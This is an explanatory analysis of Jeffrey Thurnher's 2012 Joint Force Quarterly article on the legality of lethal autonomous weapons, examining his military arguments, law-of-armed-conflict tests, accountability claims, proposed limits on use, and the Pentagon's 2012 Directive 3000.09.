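# Jeffrey S. Thurnher's "No One at the Controls" (2012) and the Legality of Autonomous Weapons

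## The 2012 article and its military case for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. In *No One at the Controls*, Thurnher (2012) argued that the United States would come to need such weapons, that the law of war would permit them in most circumstances, and that commanders should still restrict their use. The article, subtitled "Legal Implications of Fully Autonomous Targeting", appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the US National Defense University (issue 67, fourth quarter 2012, pages 77 to 84). It was out by October 26, when Richard Forno posted a summary of its argument to the Infowarrior mailing list.

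Jeffrey S. Thurnher was then a major in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the US Army's legal branch, and taught in the International Law Department of the Naval War College. He had spent four years as an intelligence officer in Germany and Kosovo before studying law. As a military lawyer, he also served in Afghanistan and in a NATO post in Germany, and he later became a colonel, according to *COL Jeffrey S. Thurnher*, a profile on the West Point law blog Articles of War.

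Thurnher wrote for operational commanders, the officers who plan campaigns and decide which forces to send. He wanted them to think about autonomous weapons early, while they could still influence what the military built and the doctrine for using it. He called the weapons "lethal autonomous robots", or LARs, a term that covered machines on land, in the air, and on or under the sea. Public debate about them intensified soon after the article appeared. Within weeks, the Pentagon issued its first directive on such weapons, and Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* (2012), the first major report by campaigners against them.

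### The law and the human in the loop

The law of armed conflict (LOAC), also called international humanitarian law, governs how belligerents may fight. Some of its rules come from treaties, which bind the states that join them. Others are customary rules, which arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and these can bind even a state that has joined no treaty. The United States has never joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the main rules on attacks, but it accepts many of the treaty's rules as customary law.

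In 2012 no treaty dealt with autonomous targeting, and Thurnher saw no international consensus on it, so only the general rules of armed conflict applied. He relied repeatedly on *New Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2011) by Darren Stewart, a British Army colonel at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law. Stewart had described those rules as flexible enough to cope with new weapons, although states had at times banned a weapon outright.

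Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when it may use force. They are often stricter than the law, so a soldier can make a lawful attack that violates them.

With a "human in the loop", a person must approve each attack. The American Security Project, a US think tank, contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who watches a machine act within preset limits and can stop it. Thurnher reported that the United States was committed, "at the moment", to keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting. He cited the U.S. Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, whose goals included protected, positive control over the weapons that unmanned systems carry, but also more automation, up to "appropriate levels of autonomy, as determined by the Warfighter". The commitment was therefore a current practice that the same planners expected to revisit. Thurnher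 thought legal uncertainty was one of the main reasons it had lasted.

### Why the weapons seemed close in 2012

Thurnher drew his evidence about technology mostly from the few years before he wrote. He cited Watson, the IBM computer that beat human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy* in February 2011. Watson used more than 100 statistical algorithms to work out which words most probably went with which answers. He also cited Google's driverless car project, whose seven cars had covered about 140,000 miles on California roads without an accident and with only occasional human help. The project had grown out of a Stanford University car that won a $2 million Pentagon prize in 2005 for navigating 130 miles of desert. Thurnher attributed both advances to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and acts on them, and he expected future LARs to rely on it when deciding whether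 and how to attack.

He then turned to military hardware. The Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, could already find, track and destroy incoming missiles on its own. The Global Hawk surveillance drone could fly itself to a patrol area its operators had marked out. The Army was working on systems to shoot down artillery shells faster than any person could react, and military researchers imagined infantry units of 150 soldiers and 2,000 robots.

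Thurnher wrote that the number of US military drones had grown from fewer than 50 in 2000 to over 7,000 in 2010. He took the figures from *Use of Unmanned Systems to Combat Terrorism* by Pedrozo (2011), a colleague in his department, who put the total at over 6,000 in 2008 and over 7,000 by March 2010.

All this made a reasonable case that the military would use many more unmanned machines, but a weaker one that it would use machines that choose whom to kill. The drone count covered aircraft whose weapons people still fired by remote control. Watson answered trivia questions, and the Google cars had to avoid people, not sort them into fighters and civilians. Thurnher also quoted Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, as saying that technology for "fully autonomous military strikes" already existed. Dahm's article, published in *The Wall Street Journal*, was titled "Killer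 Drones Are Science Fiction", which fits poorly with Thurnher's use of it.

Thurnher did not discuss two machines that came much closer to his LARs and would have been better evidence. *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (Hilliker, 2010), a Navy officer's student paper at Thurnher's own college, had already described both. Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radar and dives into it. The SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry robot in the Korean demilitarized zone, has a mode in which it can fire without human approval.

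Forecasts of when such weapons would be common varied. Thurnher opened his article with a prediction by P. W. Singer, author of the 2009 book *Wired for War*, that autonomous robots would be the battlefield norm within twenty years. Experts cited by Human Rights Watch thought fully autonomous weapons could arrive in 20 to 30 years. In January 2013, a few months after his article, Thurnher (2013) wrote more cautiously in *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that most robotics experts did not expect the weapons on the battlefield for a number of years.

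### Staff and cost

Thurnher's military case begins with staffing. By his account, a single tethered drone, meaning one that depends on a communications link to a human operator, took "scores of people" to run, including pilots, technicians and intelligence analysts. He expected budget cuts to shrink the uniformed force, and concluded that keeping a human in the loop for every unmanned system would cost too much. In his view, autonomous systems would be cheaper, need fewer supervisors, and make up for the shortage of personnel.

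Drones did place a real burden on staffing. Pedrozo recorded that the Air Force was raising its number of drone pilots and operations staff from 450 to 1,100 by 2012, and that in 2009 it had trained more drone pilots than fighter pilots. Thurnher took his forecast of savings from *Killer Robots*, Armin Krishnan's 2009 book on the legality and ethics of autonomous weapons, and did not compare the costs of a tethered drone and an autonomous one. An earlier Naval War College paper, Guetlein's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2005), stated that unmanned systems cost one-third as much as manned platforms to buy and two-thirds as much to operate. But those figures compare aircraft with and without a crew on board, and tethered drones already provide that saving.

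An autonomous drone still needs technicians and people to gather the intelligence commanders use to decide where to send it. Much of the possible saving lies in flying, which a military can automate without handing over the decision to fire. Defense researchers were already moving in that direction. *Autonomous Systems*, a paper on work in the Defense Department's laboratories, argued that the cost of manpower required a move beyond "one-man, one-joystick, one-vehicle" to several vehicles under one operator. The Air Force's long-range plan, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), likewise had one pilot controlling several drones at once. On cost alone, a military might stop there and have fewer humans who still approve every attack. This arrangement comes under strain when many of the drones find targets at once and one operator has to respond to them all.

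### Speed

That strain is the core of Thurnher's argument about tempo. A remote operator has to receive a picture, understand it, decide, and send an order back. If the enemy's machines act faster than this, the order comes too late, however good the operator's judgment. Thurnher wrote that future battles would probably move so fast that human controllers might be unable to direct drones against enemy actions in time, and that a force without fully autonomous systems might not be able to compete with one that had them.

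Thurnher was drawing on ideas that had circulated in the US military for a decade. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, had suggested that later generations might see tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines", a remark that Air & Space Forces Magazine later quoted. Guetlein predicted that autonomous weapons would shorten the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage, from hours to minutes and eventually to seconds. He expected the human in the loop to then become its "weakest link", which would force commanders to remove the human from the process. Thurnher summed up his whole military case with a phrase from Singer's book, arguing that future weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct.

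Thurnher cited Stewart for the claim about tempo, but Stewart's article is a legal survey, not a study of reaction times. Neither Thurnher nor Guetlein timed or simulated an engagement. The article's best support for the claim is its hardware examples. A missile skimming toward a ship leaves only seconds to act, and a Phalanx that had to wait for approval of each shot could easily be useless. But Phalanx defends a ship against missiles, where delay can be fatal and nobody is inside the target. In an attack, the attacker tends to choose the moment, and the target may be a person or a vehicle whose identity is in doubt. Thurnher generalized from defensive systems to all LARs without arguing that the time pressure is the same.

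Speed is also a risk, because a fast machine leaves little time to stop a mistake. Hilliker described an automated South African anti-aircraft gun that malfunctioned during a live-fire exercise in 2007. Its operators could not shut it down, and it fired until its magazine was empty, killing nine people and wounding 14.

The argument still had supporters in September 2026, when an article in War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, argued that systems operating at machine speed would probably cancel out whatever modest advantages humans have as decision-makers.

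### Cut links

Thurnher argued that tethered systems "may be incredibly vulnerable" because they could not complete their missions without a constant connection, and adversaries were getting better at jamming satellite communications and at cyber attack.

Suppose an armed drone is circling over a coast where the enemy has a mobile air-defense radar. The drone sends video by satellite to an operator thousands of miles away, who would identify the radar and order the drone to fire. If the enemy jams the link, the video freezes and no order can reach the drone. Its autopilot can still fly it, typically in circles or home along a stored route, but the drone cannot attack without the operator's order.

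Now suppose the commander sends a Harpy. According to Hilliker, people set the drone's search area and target types before launch. It then follows its route, listening for enemy radar with a passive receiver. When it detects a suitable signal, it flies into the source and detonates a 32-kilogram warhead. The attack does not depend on the satellite link, so jamming the link would not stop it. But if the commander learns after launch that the radar stands next to a school, no message will get through to call off the attack. Hilliker imagined an enemy exploiting the drone's simplicity by attaching radar emitters to hospitals and school buses.

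Operators of three kinds of military robot told Singer, whose account Hilliker used, that electromagnetic interference had made them lose control. Some robots stopped, while others drove off the road or came back toward their own side. Insurgents in Iraq had also used a $26 program to intercept video from Predator drones, though they had not taken control of the aircraft. So there was evidence in 2012 that the links between operators and their machines were fragile, but an enemy able to cut them across a whole theater of war was still a forecast.

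For the claim that tethered systems fail without their links, Thurnher cited *AirSea Battle* (2010), a study by Van Tol and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank in Washington. Van Tol and colleagues made the milder claim that reliance on satellites "could become a source of vulnerability" unless the United States fielded back-up communications inside the atmosphere or developed drones far more capable of scouting or striking on their own. Back-up communications would leave the operator in place. They also pointed out that US forces depend on GPS satellites for navigation and for guiding many of their bombs, so an enemy who attacks satellites could hamper an autonomous drone too.

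The type of target matters as well. Another paper from the same think tank, CSBA, compared an autonomous drone attacking a bunker or a factory with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which finds its own way to a target that its crew programmed before launch. In such an attack, people have already chosen what the weapon will hit. A cut link is therefore an argument for drones that can finish a mission alone. It is also an argument for drones that pick their own targets, but only when the target moves or was unknown at launch.

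### China, Iran and the fear of falling behind

Near the end of the article, Thurnher suggested that lethal autonomous robots (LARs) might be the best way to counter both China's jamming and cyber attack capabilities and swarms of Iranian patrol boats. The Chinese threat fits his argument about communications links, and the Iranian one fits his argument about tempo, because many small boats could close on a ship from several directions faster than operators could assign weapons to them.

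Thurnher cited a more substantial study for China than for Iran. In it, Van Tol and colleagues described a war in which Chinese forces would try within minutes to leave US and allied forces "deaf, dumb and blind" by destroying or jamming their satellites and attacking their networks. The United States would suffer more from this than China, whose command network could run through buried fiber-optic cable. They called the scenario a planning experiment that assumed China would keep building up its forces for another decade, and they stressed that they were not predicting a war. On Iran, Thurnher gave a single phrase and one source, a March 2012 Bloomberg News report with a headline about lasers, a spy plane and sensors. He did not explain how an autonomous weapon would distinguish a Revolutionary Guard boat from a fishing boat in a crowded gulf.

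Thurnher concluded from these threats that autonomous targeting would probably spread to states and armed groups around the world, and that the United States "should fully commit itself" to the technology to avoid being overtaken. Guetlein had urged much the same seven years earlier, adding that Washington should act early to shape international policy. Hilliker was more cautious and would have used the weapons only where saving soldiers' lives mattered more than the damage to public opinion when a robot killed the wrong person. This condition favored their use in total war but ruled it out in most counterinsurgency.

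As evidence that a race had begun, Thurnher wrote that many nations, including China, were developing "advanced systems with autonomous features". By that standard the United States had long been in the race, with Phalanx and Global Hawk, while still requiring a person to approve lethal attacks. Such features do not show whether a rival plans to remove human approval. A Chinese planner could also use Thurnher's argument, citing the American commitment he wanted as a reason for China to make the same one. Thurnher did not consider whether the rivals might do better to restrain one another. He thought the technology would probably spread whatever the United States did, and he told commanders that the legal concerns holding their country back did not appear to be an obstacle.

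## The legal argument: four principles and four objections

Thurnher first wrote that the law of armed conflict would "arguably" permit LARs in most circumstances. Later he made the stronger claim that it would probably permit them in "the vast majority of circumstances". He was predicting how existing rules would apply to machines that nobody had yet built. He conceded that many legal commentators disagreed and that the issues remained "unresolved".

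Thurnher did not use the phrase "unlawful per se" when discussing LARs in 2012. Lawyers reserve it for weapons that are illegal whatever the target or setting, such as biological weapons. He adopted it only in 2013, when he also separated the law on weapons from the law on their use. He also did not explain whether the "circumstances" he had in mind were wars, missions or single attacks. He can hardly have meant most of the fighting his readers had just done, because the United States had spent the previous decade mostly fighting insurgents, and he thought LARs were least suitable for that kind of war.

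He tested LARs against four principles of *jus in bello*, the law on how wars are fought: military necessity, distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering.

### Necessity, distinction and suffering

Military necessity requires a force to direct its attacks at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Thurnher expected commanders to satisfy this principle before launch by programming a LAR to recognize and attack only specific targets or types of target. If every programmed target was a valid military objective, the robot's attacks would comply.

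The argument works well for tanks and warships, which are military by nature, but less well for objects that become targets through use. If enemy soldiers move into a school, it can become a military objective and then stop being one when they leave. Additional Protocol I applies the test "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a correct target list can become wrong within an hour of launch. Thurnher saw a difficulty with targets not on the list, for example when LARs rush to help friendly troops under attack. He thought self-defense would satisfy military necessity there, though commanders might still want to forbid such attacks.

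Thurnher soon stopped treating necessity as a separate test. He and Michael Schmitt, the chairman of his department, described it in a longer article, *Out of the Loop* (2013), as a principle underlying the whole body of law. In their view, the definition of a military objective already includes it.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Thurnher expected LARs to do this consistently by recognizing uniforms and other distinctive signs. He relied on a page of Krishnan's *Killer Robots* and cited no tests of any machine. Recognizing uniforms would also not be enough, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering, which the article does not mention. In a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) argued that launching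 an autonomous weapon unable to recognize surrender would be unlawful.

Many fighters wear no uniform, and the law protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Thurnher admitted that such participation would be hard to recognize, for robots as well as people. But he thought, following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that robots had an advantage because they have no need to protect themselves. A soldier who sees a man holding what may be a rifle might shoot out of fear, whereas a commander could order a LAR to hold fire until someone shot at it and so revealed himself as a combatant.

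This is an advantage over a soldier, but a remotely controlled robot has it too, since its operator is out of danger. The argument therefore supports unmanned weapons in general more than autonomous ones. Waiting to be shot at also gives up some of the speed that led Thurnher to favor autonomy. And a shot from a crowd shows that someone in it is hostile, but not who.

The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants from weapons that aggravate their injuries for no military purpose, such as a warhead filled with glass, whose fragments complicate medical treatment. Thurnher argued that a LAR firing standard American munitions would comply. In January 2013, he explained more clearly that the rule concerns the warhead, and a machine's decision to fire it does not change the wound. This is the most secure of his four arguments, and it does not depend on any forecast about artificial intelligence.

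### Proportionality and the casualty limit

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful, depending on what the attacker could expect beforehand. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes 15 because of unpredictable events. He has not broken the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive.

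No treaty defines "excessive", so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same situation. Saxon cites an early version of this test from a 2000 report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, written for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. The report proposed the standard of the "reasonable military commander" because commanders with different training and combat experience might weigh the same attack differently.

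Thurnher admitted that this standard might be an obstacle. Humans had always made the judgment, and he found it "unclear" whether a robot's assessment of what was excessive could ever suffice. To get around the problem, he suggested that commanders could use LARs where the law allows more civilian harm, such as against very valuable targets or a declared enemy force in intense fighting. Alternatively, they could set a limit on the expected civilian casualties for a mission and require a LAR to get human approval before any attack that it calculated would exceed the limit.

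The limit leaves the machine with the part of the problem it is suited to. The US military already has a method for estimating civilian casualties, based on a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher saw no reason a machine could not do these calculations. But while the estimate determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, that officer still has to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage.

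A preset limit builds a value for the military advantage into the machine before it meets the target. Call the limit L, and let H be the number of civilian deaths the robot expects from an attack. The robot fires on its own if H is no greater than L. Now let M be the most deaths a reasonable commander would accept for that target at that moment. The attack is proportionate if H is no greater than M. The limit therefore guarantees a proportionate attack only as long as L is no greater than M. (In reality M is a blurred range, and the law also counts injuries and damage to property.)

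Schmitt and Thurnher supplied a figure for L, writing that in high-intensity conflict "valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable". They also explained that M varies because a tank firing on friendly troops is worth more than one far from the front, and a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. The table applies their limit of one civilian per tank to three tanks, with the other numbers assumed for illustration.

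| Enemy tank | Deaths a reasonable commander would accept (M) | Deaths expected (H) | Robot with a limit of one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing in heavy fighting | 1 | 1 | Fires | Proportionate attack |
| Shelling friendly troops | 3 | 2 | Stops and asks | Proportionate attack delayed or lost |
| Retreating with a beaten army | 0 | 1 | Fires | Disproportionate attack |

If the tank's value rises, a fixed limit delays the attacker, who may also lose the target if enemy jamming prevents anyone from answering the robot's request. If the tank's value falls, the robot kills a civilian unlawfully while following its instructions exactly, and nothing triggers a request to a human.

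The limit also does not specify what the robot should count. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a family of four is in a farmhouse beside the tank, and that the attack would kill everyone inside. The expected number of deaths is 0.8, which is under the limit, although the attack will kill either nobody or four people. It is also unclear whether the robot should add up deaths across a mission. A limit of one civilian per tank would allow twelve deaths in an attack on twelve tanks, whereas a limit of one for the whole mission would stop the robot much sooner. In 2012 Thurnher wrote of a limit for a mission, and in 2013 he and Schmitt applied it to each target.

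Schmitt and Thurnher recognized that a tank's value depends on the situation, and concluded that the limit would have to be either very conservative or adjustable. If the limit was fixed and a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths, the commander would not send the robot. That works if the commander knows before launch what the state of the battle will be when the robot finds its target.

They described three ways of adjusting the limit. Operators could set it before each launch, change it remotely while the robot was searching for targets, or eventually let the robot change it by rules written in advance. Those rules might allow more civilian harm when the robot found a concentration of tanks instead of one, or a tank heading toward the front instead of away from it. In January 2013, Thurnher had proposed something similar, a sliding scale that human operators would update regularly,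 but he wrote that these "complicated issues would need to be resolved" before autonomous weapons could comply.

Each method has a drawback. A limit set at launch goes out of date, and Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that sending the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since it was last programmed. Remote updates need the communications link, whose vulnerability was one of Thurnher's main reasons for wanting autonomy. Underwater or under heavy jamming, operators probably couldn't adjust the limit after launch. Rules inside the robot would still work under jamming, but they rely on crude signs of military value. For example, a tank driving away from the front may be retreating or moving to attack from the flank.

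Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to make robust judgments of military advantage soon. They argued that humans would still make the judgment, but earlier, when they programmed the weapon and ordered it into battle. The legal test would then be whether the commander's decision to send that weapon, with those settings, into that place was reasonable. They added that proportionality has never required precision from humans and that machines should not be held to a stricter standard.

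Commanders already make some judgments this way. Saxon recounts that President Clinton was aghast to learn that nobody could turn back the cruise missiles US forces had launched at Iraq's intelligence headquarters in Baghdad. The planners of that attack knew which building the missiles would hit, whereas a commander who launches a LAR approves a range of possible attacks, some on targets that nobody has yet found. Saxon argues that war is too unpredictable to program a machine for every contingency. This is a strong argument against using a LAR for a long hunt through towns, but it is weak when the mission is short and over empty desert, because the commander can then foresee nearly everything that matters.

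### Humans, lasers and holistic judgment

Thurnher then addressed four objections from critics. One was that the law assumes a human makes the decision to kill, and that removing people from that decision would be morally wrong. He replied that the law had adapted to submarines, helicopters and nuclear weapons, and that LARs were not a drastic enough change to require discarding it.

His examples are poor, because people decide when to use all three. They show that the law can absorb new tools, but the objection is about who makes the decision. The wording of the law gives the critics some support. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for instance, places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon" an attack. Thurnher also comes close to conceding that the law does not fully cover LARs yet when he writes that it "can evolve" to cover them. He does not answer the moral half of the objection.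 Schmitt and Thurnher's later argument, that a human decides by programming and launching the weapon, is a much better reply, at least for attacks that the human could foresee.

Thurnher also left out the Martens Clause, a provision first adopted in 1899. In cases that treaties do not cover, it keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause could therefore give a partly moral objection a legal basis. Schmitt and Thurnher argued in 2013 that it only fills gaps, and that modern treaties and customary law leave few.

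Other critics compared LARs to blinding lasers, which states had banned as abhorrent although the technology existed. Thurnher answered that people objected to those lasers because of the injury they caused, whereas LARs would fire ordinary munitions and differ only in who or what controls them. This answers the concern about suffering, but it does not show that states ban weapons only because of the wounds they cause. Most states have also banned antipersonnel mines, largely because the victim sets them off and a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. That concern is much closer to the one about LARs. Schmitt and Thurnher later gave a more practical reason to doubt a ban: states lost little by giving up permanently blinding lasers, because temporarily blinding ones can generally do the same job.

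The last objection also concerns proportionality. Stewart had argued that a robot could not "holistically weigh" an attack, even if it could count the expected dead. Thurnher replied that the law requires belligerents only to balance military advantage against civilian harm, and nowhere says the judgment must be holistic. He is right about the legal wording, but critics doubted that a machine could do this balancing. The 2000 report on Yugoslavia, which Saxon quotes, observed that the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". Thurnher also answered that the commander's casualty limit might itself supply the holistic judgment. It can do so only as long as the target's military value remains what the commander assumed.

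### Accountability and the Geneva Conventions

Critics also feared that nobody would be held accountable if a robot unlawfully killed civilians. Thurnher cited Stewart's reference to a "visceral human desire to find an individual accountable" but replied that the law does not definitively require individual accountability. He wrote that international law only forbids states to absolve themselves of liability for a grave breach of the laws of war, so the state would probably be responsible for what a lethal autonomous robot did. He compared such a case to a sophisticated mine that explodes when it should not and injures a civilian.

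For the rule on states, Thurnher cites article 147 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, on wounded and sick soldiers, in note 75. But that treaty, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1949 Geneva Convention I* (1949), ends at article 64. Article 147 belongs to the Fourth Convention, on civilians, and the Irish Statute Book's *Geneva Conventions Act, 1962* (1962) lists it beside article 50 of the First as the provision on grave breaches. Article 147 only defines those breaches. The rule Thurnher described is in article 148 of the Fourth Convention, and its counterpart in the First is article 51.

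The rule exists, so the wrong citation matters little by itself. The neighboring articles are a bigger problem, because they make state liability an addition to the prosecution of individuals rather than a substitute for it. Article 49 of the First Convention requires each state to search for people alleged to have committed or ordered grave breaches, and to try them, whatever their nationality, or hand them over to another state that will. Article 50 includes "wilful killing" and torture among the grave breaches. Article 51 bars states from absolving themselves or one another of liability for these breaches.

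All four Conventions contain these duties. *The Geneva Conventions of 1949*, an edition published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, groups them under the heading "Repression of Breaches". *Article 129* (2021), a chapter in a commentary on the Third Convention, describes the system as a "remarkable innovation" for its time. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also prosecute grave breaches of its rules.

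Thurnher's reply is still right about accidents. Wilful killing requires a person who acted wilfully. If a LAR kills a medic because of a fault that nobody knew about, there may be no crime and nobody to prosecute, as with the faulty mine. For breaches that are not grave, article 49 requires states only to take the measures needed to suppress them. But he wrote that the law requires no personal accountability for "any mistakes or violations", which is wrong for grave breaches. The comparison with a mine also does not address the critics' worry that a soldier who deliberately shot the same medic would face trial, while the same killing by a robot might count as a malfunction.

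By 2013 Thurnher no longer relied on the state for accountability. He and Schmitt argued that humans would always be accountable because a human must program the weapon and decide to launch it. In their view, an operator who sent a system that couldn't tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mixed would be guilty of a war crime. A commander who ordered the attack, or who knew it was coming and failed to stop it, would also be guilty. Their notes cite the duty to prosecute in article 49 of the First Geneva Convention, which Thurnher had overlooked in 2012.

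## Limits on use, and how they entered the legal argument in 2013

Because the legal questions about LARs were unsettled, Thurnher wanted commanders to add their own restrictions, and not to deploy the robots if they doubted that a particular use would be effective or lawful. He presented these restrictions as prudent and did not claim that the law required them. He expected them to increase accountability and to protect commanders and their units from violating the law.

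Some of the restrictions concern software. Commanders should build the rules of engagement, tactical directives and "national caveats" (the limits a country places on its own forces in a coalition) into a LAR's algorithms. All of these can change during a campaign, so commanders would have to update the robots quickly. If a LAR could not accept updates in the field, its commander should be able to recall and reprogram it quickly.

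Other restrictions concern the place and the target. Thurnher thought LARs best suited to areas where an attack was unlikely to harm civilians, such as underwater or Korea's demilitarized zone. CNA (2018), a US research organization that studies military operations, later suggested that militaries could similarly begin with easier settings, such as the underwater and air-defense domains, where civilians are rare or easy to identify. Thurnher also favored using LARs to attack very valuable targets wherever they were. This makes proportionality easier to satisfy, since killing an enemy general in an apartment block may justify more harm than killing a truck driver. It doesn't make distinction easier, because the robot still has to identify the general among the residents.

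Thurnher also wanted every LAR to have a human override so that a commander could shut it down or recall it immediately. He thought commanders should also set triggers, such as the preset limit on civilian casualties, that would require a LAR to get human input before attacking.

### Declared enemies and hostile behavior

The rest of his advice is about the kind of war, and it depends on the difference between two types of rules of engagement. Under status-based rules, a government declares an enemy force hostile, and its troops may then attack members of that force for belonging to it. An enemy tank crew is a target even while eating lunch beside the tank, unless the crew has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Under conduct-based rules, troops may attack only people who commit a hostile act or show hostile intent. Soldiers who see a man digging beside a road at night, for example,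 have to decide whether he is planting a bomb or clearing a drain.

Thurnher recommended LARs mainly for high-intensity wars under status-based rules, where the machine largely has to recognize equipment and uniforms. He thought them less suitable for counterinsurgency, where fighters mix with civilians, and for emergencies where the target is not on a preset list.

People also find hostile intent hard to judge. According to CNA, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, US forces saw girls cutting grass with sickles and mistook them for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. These cases weaken the assumption that a human decision protects civilians, although they don't show that a machine would have decided better.

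The advice is hard to reconcile with one of Thurnher's own examples, the swarms of Iranian patrol boats that he thought LARs might counter. Unless the United States had already declared the Iranian force hostile, an American captain would meet those boats under conduct-based rules, among tankers and fishing vessels, and Thurnher's test would leave that task to people. Emergencies raise the same problem, because friendly troops under attack need help quickly, and speed was one of his main reasons for wanting autonomy.

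### Overriding a robot after the link fails

Thurnher said that commanders should be able to shut down or recall LARs immediately. A few paragraphs later, in his conclusion, he praised LARs for their ability "to lethally strike even when communications links have been severed", but commanders could not shut them down or recall them while effective jamming blocked their signals.

Suppose a LAR with an override is hunting an enemy radar along a coast, and the enemy jams its link. The commander can no longer recall it, so someone must have decided before launch what it would do if it lost the link. If it stops attacking, the jamming has defeated it, as it would have defeated a remotely controlled drone. If it keeps attacking, the commander has no override while the jamming lasts. Thurnher did not say which he preferred.

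The conflict is less severe for recall than for guidance. An order to stop needs very little data and might get through a link too poor for video. But an officer who must approve an attack needs to know what the robot has found. Thurnher insisted that this person have "a high degree of clarity" about the situation and not act as a rubber stamp. A request for guidance may therefore need nearly as good a link as a tethered drone does.

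Waiting for an answer also takes time. A LAR that requests approval only in exceptional cases keeps most of its speed, but those cases are likely to arise at the same time. If a battle moves into a town, many robots may request approval at once. Thurnher wanted "support structures" for quick decisions, which presumably means keeping officers on standby. This would take up some of the staff that autonomy was supposed to save.

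Hurried human approval may also be a poor safeguard. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt and Thurnher used the case to argue that a human in the loop is no panacea. It also raises doubts about Thurnher's triggers, which would bring in a human at moments like that.

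The measures conflict most sharply underwater. Thurnher recommended using autonomous weapons there because few civilians are present, but he conceded that underwater robots without regular communications would be the hardest to keep up to date. Schmitt and Thurnher described an American robot vessel, then in design, that would hunt submarines for up to 90 days and would at first need human approval for any attack. A submerged robot that needed no approval could fail to receive news of a ceasefire and sink a submarine after the war had ended.

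Schmitt and Thurnher gave a partial answer in 2013. They wrote that commanders who know a weapon will operate underwater or under heavy jamming should recognize that launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgment. The commander must then be willing to accept anything the weapon might reasonably be expected to do until it returns. This works for a short attack on warships in the open ocean, but much less well for a 90-day patrol. It also gives the commander no way to correct a mistake discovered after launch.

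Some evidence supports making more of the decisions early. CNA reported that from 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan paid more attention to civilian risk when planning operations, partly by studying normal civilian activity in an area. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. Because soldiers there still decided at the end whether to fire, the experience supports adding human judgment before an attack but doesn't show what happens when it is removed later.

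### The Pentagon's rule for lost links

On November 21, 2012, a few weeks after the article came out, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It settled the question of lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets, or groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that such a weapon, when carried on an unmanned platform, would not choose new targets if communications failed. A drone could still finish an attack on a target its operator had already picked, but under this rule, jamming would not turn it into a LAR.

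The directive sorted weapons by how much they did for themselves and what they were for:

| Weapon and use | What the directive required |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, using lethal or other force | Ordinary approval, with the rule on lost links for unmanned platforms |
| Autonomous weapon under human supervision, defending a crewed base or vehicle from sudden or massed attack | Ordinary approval, as long as the weapon did not select people as targets |
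| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment | Ordinary approval |
| Any other use of these weapons | Approval by two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding |

Most of the LARs Thurnher had in mind belong in the last row. The directive did not ban them, and in cases of urgent military need the deputy secretary could waive every requirement of the senior review except the legal one. The directive also did not require a human in the loop, although even officers have misread it that way. In February 2021, a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think tank analysis, called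 him "simply wrong". The directive required only that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it did not specify when a person had to exercise that judgment.

The 2012 directive required a weapon to break off an attack, or ask an operator before continuing, if it could not finish in the time its commander intended. This requirement resembles Thurnher's triggers, but the directive's reference list contains only other Pentagon documents, so the resemblance is no evidence that Thurnher influenced it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version.

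### From advice to legal test

In his January 2013 note, Thurnher divided the law into two parts, citing a draft by Schmitt. Weapons law determines whether a weapon is lawful at all. It prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific target or that cause unnecessary suffering. Targeting law determines whether a particular use is lawful, and it requires distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

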